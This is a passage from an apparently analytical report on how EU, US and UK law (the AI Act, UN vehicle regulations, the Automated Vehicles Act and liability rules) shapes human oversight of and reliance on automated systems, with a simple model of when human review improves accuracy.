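Article 14(4)(b) addresses over-reliance but does not mention under-reliance. A provider worried about fines might therefore design its system to make overseers doubt it, for instance by attaching a warning to every score. In the earlier example of a hundred cases, an inspector checking only for automation bias would give a high rating to the user who rejected nearly all the wrong outputs, even though that user also rejected many right ones.

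Laux and Ruschemeier note that when a provider's caution leads to needless overrides, the deployer bears the losses and the people subject to the decisions may have their rights violated. They suggest that legislators may have accepted this deliberately, preferring some human error to a gradual transfer of decisions to machines. A provider could instead predict how overseers will react and design the outputs to minimize the expected harm from errors, but this would go beyond what the provision requires. It could also mean showing clerks something other than the system's best estimate.

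Article 14(4)(a) provides some protection against excessive doubt because it requires that overseers be able to understand a system's capacities as well as its limitations. Overseers learn little about either from a warning that appears equally on strong and weak scores.

### Standards that follow the research

Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following harmonised standards, which are European technical standards. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that these standards refer to the current state of research on how people and AI work together. This would include other biases, such as algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. Providers, and ideally deployers, would have to keep up with research on what causes these biases and how to remedy them. Regulatory law already contains many similar clauses that refer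 to the state of technology.

They would have liked such a clause in Article 14 itself but thought an amendment unlikely in the near future. The EU amended the Act a year later but left Article 14 unchanged.

They also raise objections to their own proposal. Industry may capture the bodies that write standards, and experts disagree about whether standards should contain detailed rules or flexible principles. The best safeguard might be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they doubt that legislators or standards bodies would require such costly tests for every high-risk system. They suggest a cheaper alternative, a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified.

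The most serious objection is that psychologists are unsure what causes automation bias in many high-risk uses and how it interacts with algorithm aversion. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to respond by scrutinising experts' credentials and giving more weight to independent institutions. That may help a judge choose between two experts, but a small software company still has to decide what to show users. Experiments are needed to determine whether warnings reduce over-reliance at all.

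### A weaker duty to teach staff

In July 2026 the EU relaxed the broadest of the Act's awareness duties. Article 4 has applied since February 2025 to providers and deployers of all AI systems, including those that are not high-risk. It originally required them to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. They must now take measures to support the development of that literacy, but they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual.

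Suppose a bank gives 100 clerks a one-hour course and 40 fail the final test. Under the old text, a regulator could have asked whether the clerks' literacy was sufficient and whether the bank had done its best. Under the new text, the bank can probably cite the course as evidence that it complied. The old text already didn't require the bank to succeed with everyone, because it said "to their best extent", so the change is smaller than it appears. Once Article 26(2) applies, the bank still can't assign the 40 clerks to oversee a high-risk system until they acquire the necessary competence.

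Legislators gave their reasons in recital 8 of the amending regulation's preamble. Companies and other stakeholders had reported that a strict duty to ensure sufficient literacy did not suit every kind of provider and deployer. Data also indicated that the duty created an extra compliance burden, particularly for smaller enterprises. The legislators added that AI literacy should be a strategic priority regardless of legal obligations and penalties. The recital contains no evidence on whether staff had begun to use AI systems better or worse in the year and a half since the duty took effect.

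The Commission and member states must now support companies' efforts, and the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, must recommend common objectives.

### Telling people that AI is involved

Article 50 contains the Act's main disclosure duties. They have applied since 2 August 2026, whether or not a system is high-risk.

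| What the duty is meant to reveal | Who must act | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| A person is interacting with an AI system | Provider | This is already obvious |
| AI generated or manipulated some audio, images, video or text | Provider, with a machine-readable mark | The system only assists with standard editing |
| An emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system is in use on a person | Deployer | Some lawful uses against crime |
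| An image, recording or video is a deepfake | Deployer | Evidently artistic or satirical works need only a less intrusive disclosure |
| AI generated or manipulated a published text on a matter of public interest | Deployer | A person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility |

The first duty is to tell users, from the start of the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, it applies to AI systems designed for a genuine two-way exchange in which the system communicates directly with a person. The duty does not apply where the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person, but the Commission wants providers to interpret this exception narrowly. A chat window with a cartoon robot and the name "RoboHelp" might qualify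 for the exception, but a fluent voice on the telephone probably would not.

Article 50's disclosure duty does not cover systems that work only in the background, so it does not require anyone to tell a loan applicant that software produced their score. From December 2027, Article 26(11) will require deployers of many high-risk systems to tell people when a system makes or helps make decisions about them. California's SB 947 will likewise require employers to notify workers.

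People need software to read the machine-readable marks that providers must add to outputs, so a deployer that publishes a deepfake can't rely on the provider's mark and must add a label that people can see or hear. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to start marking outputs. This grace period did not cover the other duties in Article 50.

In July 2026 the European Commission (2026) approved draft guidelines on these requirements. The guidelines will take effect only after their formal adoption in every official language. National authorities do most of the enforcement and can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

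The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* states that disclosure should help people "calibrate their trust and reliance on AI", a purpose that trust research describes in similar terms. A notice that only tells people they are dealing with AI gives them little basis for doing this. If one bank's chatbot answers 95% of questions correctly and another's answers 60%, both banks can display the same notice, and customers of both will rely on their existing views of AI in general. Article 13 requires information on accuracy for deployers of high-risk systems, but Article 50 requires nothing similar for the public.

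### Text that a person has reviewed

The exception to disclosure for reviewed text applies only if the text has undergone "human review or editorial control", as the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the Act, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A blogger who carefully checks an AI-written article must therefore still label it if nobody takes editorial responsibility for it.

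The European Commission requires review to be done by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, who must deliberately examine the substance of the text, not just correct its spelling and grammar. Editorial control means that an editor has the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses that authority in practice.

A local newspaper might use AI to write 40 reports a week on council meetings. It can publish them without a label if an editor checks the names, votes and budget figures against the minutes, but it must label them if the editor only runs a spell-check. Readers can't tell whether an unlabelled report is a reporter's work, checked AI output or unchecked AI output that the newspaper should have labelled. The exception also gives publishers a reason to describe a quick skim as a review, much as the GDPR gives a bank a reason to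 describe an employee's click as a human decision. A regulator could ask for the editor's corrections or compare the AI drafts with the published versions, and a newspaper that had changed only commas in six months would have to explain why it hadn't labelled the reports.

### Two American triggers

Under Article 50, a provider must disclose a chatbot unless its nature is obvious. Two American states use different triggers.

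Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, as amended in 2025, generally requires a business to disclose its use of generative AI only if a consumer clearly asks whether they are dealing with a human or AI. Stricter rules apply to licensed occupations. For example, a clinic must disclose its use of AI without being asked if its chatbot collects health information and gives medical advice that a patient might act on.

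California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which imitate human company and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes ordinary customer service bots. The operator must give clear notice that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it was human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose the use of AI. During a long conversation, it must remind the minor at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that it is time for a break.

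Disclosure duties would differ by jurisdiction for a companion app with a human name and a realistic photograph, whose adult users mostly suspect that it is software but aren't sure. In the EU, the provider must tell them, because the answer isn't obvious. In California, the operator could argue that a reasonable person who suspects the truth has not been misled. In Utah, the operator can wait until a user asks, but a user who is completely fooled has the least reason to ask.

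Utah's rule is the easiest to test, since an investigator can ask the chatbot whether it is an AI and read the reply. In California, a court may have to decide what a reasonable person would have believed. Users there who are injured by a violation can sue for the greater of $1,000 per violation or their actual losses.

California's three-hour reminder differs from the other notices because the minor should already know that the chatbot is software. It repeats this fact to interrupt a long conversation, so its success depends on whether the minor takes a break.

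## What the law requires: conformity assessment, user monitoring and liability

Training courses and notices inform people but do not change the machine. Other legal instruments regulate the machine before it is sold, require monitoring of the user while it runs, or determine who is liable when it fails.

These instruments differ in whether they test the machine alone or together with its user. In the earlier example of a hundred cases, testing only the software would not show how either user handled its errors.

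### How a high-risk system gets its CE mark

Conformity assessment under the AI Act begins with classification. A system can be high-risk because it is a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as many medical devices, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification. The bank's credit-scoring software falls under Annex III and is high-risk even though a clerk makes the final decision. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines state that human involvement does not affect classification because it does not change the system's intended purpose.

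The provider then compiles a technical file describing the system's design, data, testing and risk management. The file must include an assessment of the human oversight measures the system needs. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form.

The next step is the assessment, which follows one of two procedures. Under internal control, the provider checks its own quality management system, compares the technical file with the Act's requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plans match the file. Under the alternative, the checks are done by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority. It can demand more evidence or run its own tests before it issues a certificate.

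If the system passes its conformity assessment, the provider signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database before selling it (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?*, 2026). After the sale, the provider must collect data on how the system performs and report serious incidents to the authorities. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

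A software company could complete all of these steps without watching a clerk use its product. The Act requires it to consider what knowledge and training its customers' staff are likely to have, and to build in the oversight measures of Article 14. But the procedure does not expressly require the company to show clerks some wrong scores and count how many they accept. Under Laux and Ruschemeier's stricter reading of Article 14, the measures must actually work, and a company would find that hard to show without a test of this kind.

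### Which systems need an outside body

Most providers of Annex III systems will assess their own systems' conformity. According to the preamble of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the July 2026 amendment, only the biometric systems in Annex III currently involve notified bodies. Software that ranks job candidates, grades exams or scores borrowers does not need a notified body.

Even for biometric systems, Article 43 lets the provider choose between internal control and assessment by an outside notified body if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission can adopt in their place. Otherwise, it must use a notified body. When the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

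Manufacturers of regulated products that contain AI follow the conformity assessment procedure in the law for that product, with the AI Act's requirements added to it. A notified body that already examines a medical device will therefore examine its AI as well. Some product laws let manufacturers who follow harmonised standards assess themselves. Under the amended Article 43(3), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a manufacturer may do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. For example, a toymaker that has followed every toy safety standard must still get an outside assessment of a toy containing high-risk AI if no harmonised standard or common specification covers human oversight.

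A product remains high-risk even if its manufacturer qualifies for self-assessment. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that some companies had hoped otherwise, but the Commission's draft guidelines rule this out.

People can therefore learn little from a CE mark about who checked a system. On credit-scoring software, the mark means that the company has declared its own product compliant. If a notified body took part, its identification number appears beside the mark, but few loan applicants will see the mark or check for a number.

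### New dates and late standards

The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The main reason was the lack of harmonised standards. The law firm Cooley said that companies would otherwise have had to demonstrate compliance without finalised benchmarks. Member states had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

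A provider that follows a harmonised standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, which a regulator who thinks the system falls short must rebut. The Commission first asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed that deadline and a later one in August, according to *Σε πλήρη εφαρμογή η Πράξη της ΕΕ για την ΤΝ*, a report in the Cypriot newspaper Politis on a European Parliament briefing.

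CEN and CENELEC (2025) responded by allowing some AI standards to skip the usual formal vote if national members supported them at the enquiry stage. Comments from that stage would then have to wait for the next version. But the draft on quality management failed to win enough approval in an enquiry that closed in January 2026, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

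A final version, EN 18286:2026, has since become the first harmonised standard under the Act, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). Providers that follow it are presumed to conform with Article 17, which covers how they manage quality in their organisations. Even a company that follows it fully has no official standard to consult on whether its users can spot a wrong output. The other standards were still in development in October.

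Legislators chose fixed new dates, which will not move automatically if the remaining standards are late. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension.

Many systems will go unassessed for longer. A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the rules apply can keep selling identical units without assessing them until it significantly changes the design. If one bank bought credit-scoring software in November 2027, another could buy the same model in 2029 without anyone having assessed it under the Act. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

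Legislators also moved machinery out of the AI Act's main regime. The Commission must instead add comparable requirements to the separate machinery law, and these must apply by August 2028.

### The draft standard on human oversight

The standard most relevant to reliance is prEN 18229-3, which covers human oversight. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a notice from the German standards institute DIN, gives the draft's publication date as 7 August 2026 and the deadline for public comments in Germany as 7 October.

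The draft's table of contents, published by DIN, includes a clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. Laux and Ruschemeier had doubted that standards bodies would require such tests for every high-risk system. The two clauses together take up less than a page, and their length doesn't show whether they require a serious experiment or only vaguely recommend one. A requirement to test with representative users, including on cases where the system's output is wrong, would bring the AI Act much closer to testing the system and its user together.

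Other clauses address problems in the deployer's workplace: how quickly an overseer must react, what happens when overseers are overloaded, and when a provider may leave oversight measures to the deployer. One clause on remote biometric identification concerns the independence of reviewers, on which the value of the two-person rule depends. The drafters could still change all of these clauses. Even the final standard will be voluntary, since a provider may prove compliance in another way.

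### Medical devices and the observation of users

Medical device regulators have long dealt with products that work in the laboratory but harm patients when someone makes a mistake using them. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce the risks of use error as far as possible and to consider the users' training and surroundings. Manufacturers commonly follow the international standard IEC 62366-1, under which they test early designs with users and then evaluate the finished one.

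The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 2016 guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, explains how to run the final test. The manufacturer first identifies the critical tasks, those that could cause serious harm if a user performed them wrongly or not at all. It then recruits at least 15 representative users from each distinct group. For an infusion pump that nurses use in hospital and patients use at home, that means at least 15 nurses and 15 patients.

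Participants use the final design in realistic conditions, after the same training that real users would get. Observers record errors, near misses and signs of difficulty without helping, then ask participants what went wrong and why. If a nurse sets a dose ten times too high because the decimal point is hard to see, the manufacturer should change the display, since a warning in the manual would not make the decimal point easier to see.

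The method is better at finding design faults than at measuring how often people make mistakes. If 5% of users would make a certain error, the chance of seeing it at least once among 15 participants is about 54% (1 − 0.95¹⁵). For an error that 20% of users would make, the chance is 96%.

A usability test may also not measure over-reliance. Suppose 15 radiologists each read 20 scans with diagnostic software. If the software is right about every scan, all 15 can copy its answers and pass. If the manufacturer deliberately includes four wrong outputs, it has 60 chances to observe over-reliance, and 24 accepted errors would give a rate of 40%. The general method allows this design, but the manufacturer has to recognise accepting a wrong output as a use error worth testing.

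The manufacturer usually runs or commissions the test, and the FDA or a notified body reviews the results. This process differs from the AI Act's basic procedure more in what is tested than in who does the testing. Medical AI will fall under both regimes in Europe, and its makers will already have evidence about users that a vendor of hiring software may never collect.

### Driver assistance under UN Regulation 171

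Testing a car before sale can't ensure that its driver will keep paying attention. A driver may watch the road carefully in the first week and read messages in the second. UN vehicle rules, which the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan and many other countries apply, therefore require some cars to monitor their drivers on every trip. Under these rules, an approval authority must approve each type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it, a system the United States does not use.

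Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers driver control assistance systems, which steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible and has to keep watching the road. The car must check for physical disengagement, when the driver's hands are off the wheel but should be on it, and visual disengagement, when the driver is looking away from the road. It judges where the driver is looking from the direction of the eyes or head.

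When a driver looks away for too long, the car must prompt them to look back, no later than five seconds after it detects the disengagement. At 130 km/h the car travels about 180 metres in that time. If the driver doesn't respond, the warnings become more intense and end with an instruction to take direct control. If the driver ignores these too, the car must bring itself to a safe stop, since the driver may be ill or asleep. Drivers who remain disengaged for long periods also lose access to the system until they next start the car.

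Later amendments allow hands-free assistance on motorways under certain conditions. Holding the wheel was always weak evidence of attention, since a driver can do so while watching a film. In hands-free driving, the car relies heavily on its camera to judge attention, but a driver can face the road while thinking about something else.

Regulation 171 also requires manufacturers to describe a system's limits and forbids them from misleading customers about what it can do. Drivers may base their expectations of the system on advertisements as much as on the manual.

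### Automated lane keeping under UN Regulation 157

Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car on motorways and similar roads without the driver watching. The original version, which took effect in January 2021, limited them to 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 permit speeds up to 130 km/h and automated lane changes.

Because the driver may look away from the road, the car has to check whether they could take over. It must begin handing back control if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the seat belt. It must also detect at least two signs within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking, a deliberate movement of the head or body, or use of the car's controls. If it can't, it must warn the driver immediately. If the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, the car must issue a transition demand,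 which is an instruction to take back control.

The car keeps driving during the transition demand. It must intensify the demand within four seconds and suspend anything unrelated to driving on its built-in screens, such as a film. If the driver still does not take over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. It must normally wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting this manoeuvre, but can begin it immediately after a severe failure.

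Suppose a driver falls asleep just after the car has confirmed that they are available. The car may take 30 seconds to detect that they are no longer available, warn them for another 15, and wait ten more after the transition demand. It could therefore drive for 55 seconds, or about two kilometres at 130 km/h, with nobody able to take over before it starts to stop. This is acceptable only if the system can drive safely by itself the whole time, which is why Regulation 157 requires far more of the system than Regulation 171 does.

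If the driver takes hold of the wheel in response to a demand to take over, the car must confirm that they are attentive, for instance from their gaze, before it switches the system off. This prevents a sleepy driver from ending the automation by grabbing the wheel. It does not guarantee that the driver has noticed nearby traffic, such as a motorcycle beside the car, and Fitts and colleagues raised the same concern about air traffic controllers in 1951.

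For both regulations, the authority or its technical service examines the manufacturer's safety evidence and tests the car on a track and on the road. During the tests, someone following a script may unfasten the belt, look away or ignore a warning to check whether the car reacts in time. The tests show that the car can detect a disengaged driver, but not how often ordinary drivers will disengage or how well they will drive ten seconds after an alarm.

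The car then monitors the actual driver on every trip, which no other instrument covered so far requires. A bank could similarly have its software pause when a clerk approves ten files in a minute, but the AI Act does not require this.

### Liability and the UK Automated Vehicles Act

Liability rules influence how much people rely on automated systems by changing the consequences for the user. A driver who answers emails while using driver assistance risks prosecution and may have to pay for a crash. If the law makes someone else responsible while the car drives itself, the driver has much less reason to keep watching the road.

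The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes this change for criminal law. The government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it, ready to intervene. The Act's safety principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised vehicle has an authorised self-driving entity, a company that is responsible for how the vehicle drives and is typically its manufacturer or software developer.

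The person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge" while the self-driving feature is on. They generally commit no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance, and must be fit to drive because the car may issue a "transition demand", asking them to take over. They keep their immunity for a set period after the demand, then become responsible for the driving again, even if they have not touched the wheel.

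Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays the victim when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The victim does not have to prove that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. But the insurer owes nothing to a person in charge of the vehicle if the accident happened wholly because they negligently let it drive itself when this was inappropriate.

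These rules depend on people knowing which kind of car they are in. A driver who mistakes an assistance system for self-driving may stop watching the road despite having no immunity. The 2024 Act therefore lets ministers reserve certain terms for authorised vehicles, and makes it an offence to use them to market other vehicles to people in Great Britain. A separate offence covers marketing that is likely to confuse people about whether a vehicle can drive itself safely without monitoring, so a carmaker could not avoid the rules by showing a driver asleep instead of using the word "self-driving". Both offences address trust by targeting false beliefs, while the immunity changes the consequences of reliance.

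Most of this is not yet in operation. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but its main provisions depend on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government said it would implement the Act in full in the second half of 2027 and bring forward pilots of self-driving taxi and bus-like services to spring 2026. It also consulted that summer on which marketing terms to restrict. Private owners cannot benefit from the immunity until the government authorises a car they can buy, and until then someone using driver assistance on a British motorway remains the driver in law.

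The EU is using liability to support its product rules. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. If an injured person shows that a product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm they suffered, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the manufacturer can rebut this. A provider that skips part of a conformity assessment may therefore find it harder to defend a claim. The directive covers harm such as injury and property damage, so it does not help someone whose only loss is a refused loan.

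Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* reports that Italy has added criminal penalties for failing to adopt required technical safeguards or human oversight for high-risk AI, under a decree in force since 30 September 2026. The threat of prosecution gives companies a strong reason to document their oversight. What prosecutors accept as evidence will determine whether companies also have a reason to find out how well that oversight works.

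### Who is tested, when and by whom

| Regime | What the test covers | When | Who tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, most Annex III systems | The machine and its documents, including planned oversight measures; no express requirement to observe users | Before sale and after substantial modification; rules apply from December 2027 | The provider |
| AI Act, biometric systems | The same | The same | A notified body or public authority; the provider, if it has fully applied official standards |
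| AI Act, regulated products | The machine and its documents, plus whatever the product law requires | Before sale; rules apply from August 2028 | A notified body or the manufacturer, depending on the product law |
| Medical device usability testing | The machine with representative users | During design and before sale | The manufacturer; a regulator or notified body reviews the results |
| UN Regulation 171 | The car's response to a scripted driver; then the actual driver's hands and eyes | Before sale; then on every trip | An approval authority or its technical service; then the car |
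| UN Regulation 157 | The car's driving and handover with a scripted driver; then the actual driver's availability | Before sale; then whenever the system is on | An approval authority or its technical service; then the car |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Whether the car can drive itself safely and legally without monitoring | Before authorisation and during use; full implementation planned for the second half of 2027 | The government |
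| Liability rules | The conduct of the user, manufacturer or provider in a particular case | After harm or a suspected offence | Insurers, prosecutors and courts |

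## Theory: how each instrument should change reliance

Most of the laws described so far assume that people who check a system's outputs will improve them. Simple algebra shows when this is true and what the other instruments would have to change to make reliance more appropriate.

### When review improves accuracy

Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, and a clerk reviews every answer and can reverse it. Let *a* be the system's accuracy, *d* the share of its wrong answers that the clerk reverses, and *f* the share of its right answers that the clerk reverses. The over-reliance rate is 1 − *d*, and the under-reliance rate is *f*.

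The final answer is right if the system was right and the clerk left its output alone, or if the system was wrong and the clerk reversed it:

joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*

The system alone would have scored *a*, so review helps only if

(1 − *a*)*d* > *af*

The left side is the share of all cases in which the clerk corrects an error, and the right side is the share in which the clerk introduces one.

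A clerk who corrects 40% of a system's errors (*d*) and overturns 3% of its correct outputs (*f*) raises the accuracy of an 80% accurate system to 85.6%. The same clerk lowers the accuracy of a 95% accurate system to 94.15%, because that system has fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to overturn. The clerk's review lowers accuracy whenever the system's own accuracy is above *d*/(*d* + *f*), or about 93%.

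The more accurate a system is, the better a reviewer must be at telling wrong outputs from right ones to improve on it. With a system that is 80% accurate, the reviewer must be more than four times as likely to reverse a wrong output as a right one. That threshold rises to 19 times at 95% accuracy and 99 times at 99%.

The two users in the earlier hundred-case example both reached 83% joint accuracy with an 80% accurate system. If the system improved to 90% and neither user changed their habits, the first user's joint accuracy would rise to 90.25%, while the second's would fall to 82.1% because that user overturns many correct outputs.

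Review may also improve a system's decisions in some cases and worsen them in others. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports a proposal to automate decisions where the AI is highly confident and send people the harder ones. Suppose a system is 99% accurate on 70 easy cases and 60% accurate on 30 hard ones. The clerk with *d* = 0.40 and *f* = 0.03 raises the expected number of right answers from 87.3 to 89.8 by reviewing all 100, and to 91.6 by reviewing only the hard ones. A European bank that reviewed only the hard loan decisions would need an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR for the other 70. The plan also depends on the system's confidence scores distinguishing hard cases from easy ones, and on the clerk doing as well with the hard cases as with the others.

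### Suspicion and discernment

A reviewer can easily raise *d* by rejecting more outputs, but this usually raises *f* too. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) explains the connection with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell right advice from wrong advice from their general tendency to accept or reject advice regardless of its quality. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that measures of accuracy and agreement can fail to show that a system's design has changed how much evidence users want before they decide.

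In the standard version of the theory, which assumes normal distributions, a clerk with *d* = 0.40 and *f* = 0.03 who simply becomes more suspicious might reach *d* = 0.635 and *f* = 0.10. The clerk then catches over 50% more errors, but joint accuracy falls from 85.6% to 84.7% with the 80% accurate system, and from 94.15% to 88.7% with the 95% accurate one. The extra suspicion would help only with a less accurate system. At 60% accuracy, for example, it raises joint accuracy from 74.2% to 79.4%.

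An awareness duty that only makes clerks more suspicious could therefore cause more wrong decisions, so training has to improve their discernment.

### What each instrument would have to change

| Instrument | Change needed for better decisions | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on automating a task | The person alone must be more accurate than the system, with or without review | People lose the help of a better system |
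| Human review requirement | *d* must rise enough above zero to outweigh *f* | The reviewer overturns too many right outputs |
| Awareness duty | *d* must rise by more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times any rise in *f* | Overseers become suspicious of everything |
| Disclosure duty | Affected people must catch errors that the overseer missed | A notice reassures or alarms people without helping them find errors |
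| Conformity assessment | *a* must rise as weak systems leave the market | Overseers treat approval as a reason to check less, so *d* falls |
| User monitoring | *d* must stay up over long periods | Users learn to look attentive |
| Liability for the user | *d* must rise more than *f* costs | Users reject good outputs to protect themselves |
| Liability for the provider | *a* must rise | Users relax because someone else will pay |

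An instrument can have a bad side effect and still be worthwhile. If conformity assessment raises a system's accuracy from 80% to 90%, but the clerk trusts the CE mark so much that *d* falls from 0.40 to 0.10, joint accuracy still rises from 85.6% to 88.3%. It would have reached 91.3% if *d* had stayed at 0.40.

The effect of liability depends on which mistakes it punishes. A clerk who faces discipline only for approving bad loans on the software's advice will reject more of its approvals, good and bad. If the bank instead requires a written explanation for every departure from the software's advice, *d* and *f* will both fall. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) attributes much over-reliance to incentives that do not reward people for checking. In that study, bonuses that varied with how much human judgement was likely to add improved joint performance, but participants also completed fewer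 tasks. A bank or legislature that wants better checking should therefore expect the work to take longer.

### What the simple model leaves out

The inequality counts all errors equally, but lawmakers may consider some much worse than others. California's SB 1120 requires a clinician's decision only when an insurer denies, delays or modifies care. If the clinician reverses a wrong denial, a patient gets necessary treatment, while reversing a correct denial makes the insurer pay for unnecessary treatment. If the benefit of the first reversal is ten times the harm of the second, review helps when 10(1 − *a*)*d* > *af*. The clerk's figures easily meet this condition at 95% accuracy (0.20 against 0.0285).

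The consequences of mistakes also affect how the system is designed. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) describes systems trained to maximize the value of the joint decision, which gave up accuracy on low-confidence cases to gain it on higher-confidence ones. When mistakes had serious consequences and people were accurate enough, these systems always handed control to the person.

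The model also assumes only two possible answers, so rejecting the wrong one gives the right one. But a doctor who correctly rejects a diagnosis still has to find the right one. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who rejected an AI's wrong suggestion on hard questions reached the right answer only 28.9% of the time.

The most serious omission may be that *d* depends on *a*. If clerks check less as errors become rarer, so that *d* is 0.40 at 80% accuracy but 0.10 at 95%, review lowers the better system's accuracy from 95% to 92.65% instead of to 94.15%. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable (Knowledge at Wharton, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*). *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on the accuracy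 of the final answers, the cost of sustaining any effort grows without limit as the AI approaches perfect accuracy.

The reason is that checking changes fewer results as the system becomes more accurate. If a clerk would catch every error, but checking a file takes a dollar's worth of effort, a bonus of $5 per right answer makes checking worthwhile with an 80% accurate system, where it changes the result once in five files. With a 99.9% accurate system, the bonus would have to be $1,000. The proof assumes that reviewers never overturn right outputs (*f* = 0), so in that model review can become too expensive but can't reduce accuracy. Employers could avoid the problem by paying reviewers for something other than final accuracy, such as catching errors the employer had planted.

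Even well-motivated reviewers have limited time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications because AI makes them easier to prepare. Better screening halves the agency's error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by half.

Reviewers can also lose the skill they need. In the model in *The Institutional Window* (2026), people learn when they work through cases in which the AI fails, and their skill erodes when they leave cases to the AI. To maintain their skill, they must work through at least a share γ/(φπ + γ) of all cases, where π is the AI's failure rate, φ the speed of learning and γ the speed of erosion. If learning and erosion are equally fast, the minimum is 83% of cases when the AI fails 20% of the time and 95% when it fails 5% of the time. An organisation that met these minimums would save little labour. The minimums would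 be lower if people also learned from checking correct outputs, but they would still rise as the AI became more reliable, unless people learned as much from a correct output as from a failure.

### Adding a person to a flawed system

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that lawmakers often add a person to an automated process without regulating how the two work together. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after the lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at" that descend from the 1951 report by Fitts and colleagues. A lawmaker notices that software is inflexible and people are flexible, and concludes that combining them will give the strengths of both. The combination may instead have the weaknesses of both, with the person slowing the machine down and the machine leaving the person too little time or information to exercise judgement.

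The inequality supports them because *d* and *f* each depend on both the person and the machine. A skilled clerk may have a high *d* with one program and a low *d* with another that puts the applicant's records behind three menus.

Crootof and colleagues also complain that lawmakers rarely explain what the person is for. They list nine possible roles:

- correcting errors, including bias and outputs that do not suit the individual case
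- providing resilience by taking over or stopping the system when it fails
- justifying decisions by giving reasons
- protecting the dignity of the people affected
- being accountable when something goes wrong
- standing in for other people or their values, or serving as proof that someone has done something
- creating friction that slows the process down
- keeping a job for a human, the "warm body" role
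- linking the system to its users

Only the corrective role is directly about accuracy, and an arrangement that suits one role may not suit another. For example, a clerk with two minutes per file can slow down a bank's lending but probably can't find its errors.

One of their examples shows both the value and the limits of correction. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud and seize their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44% when a human reviewer took part. The cases may have differed in other ways, but almost any reviewer should improve a system that is usually wrong. An error rate of 44% is still terrible, and a lawmaker who asked only whether review helped would have missed the better question of why the state was using MIDAS at all.

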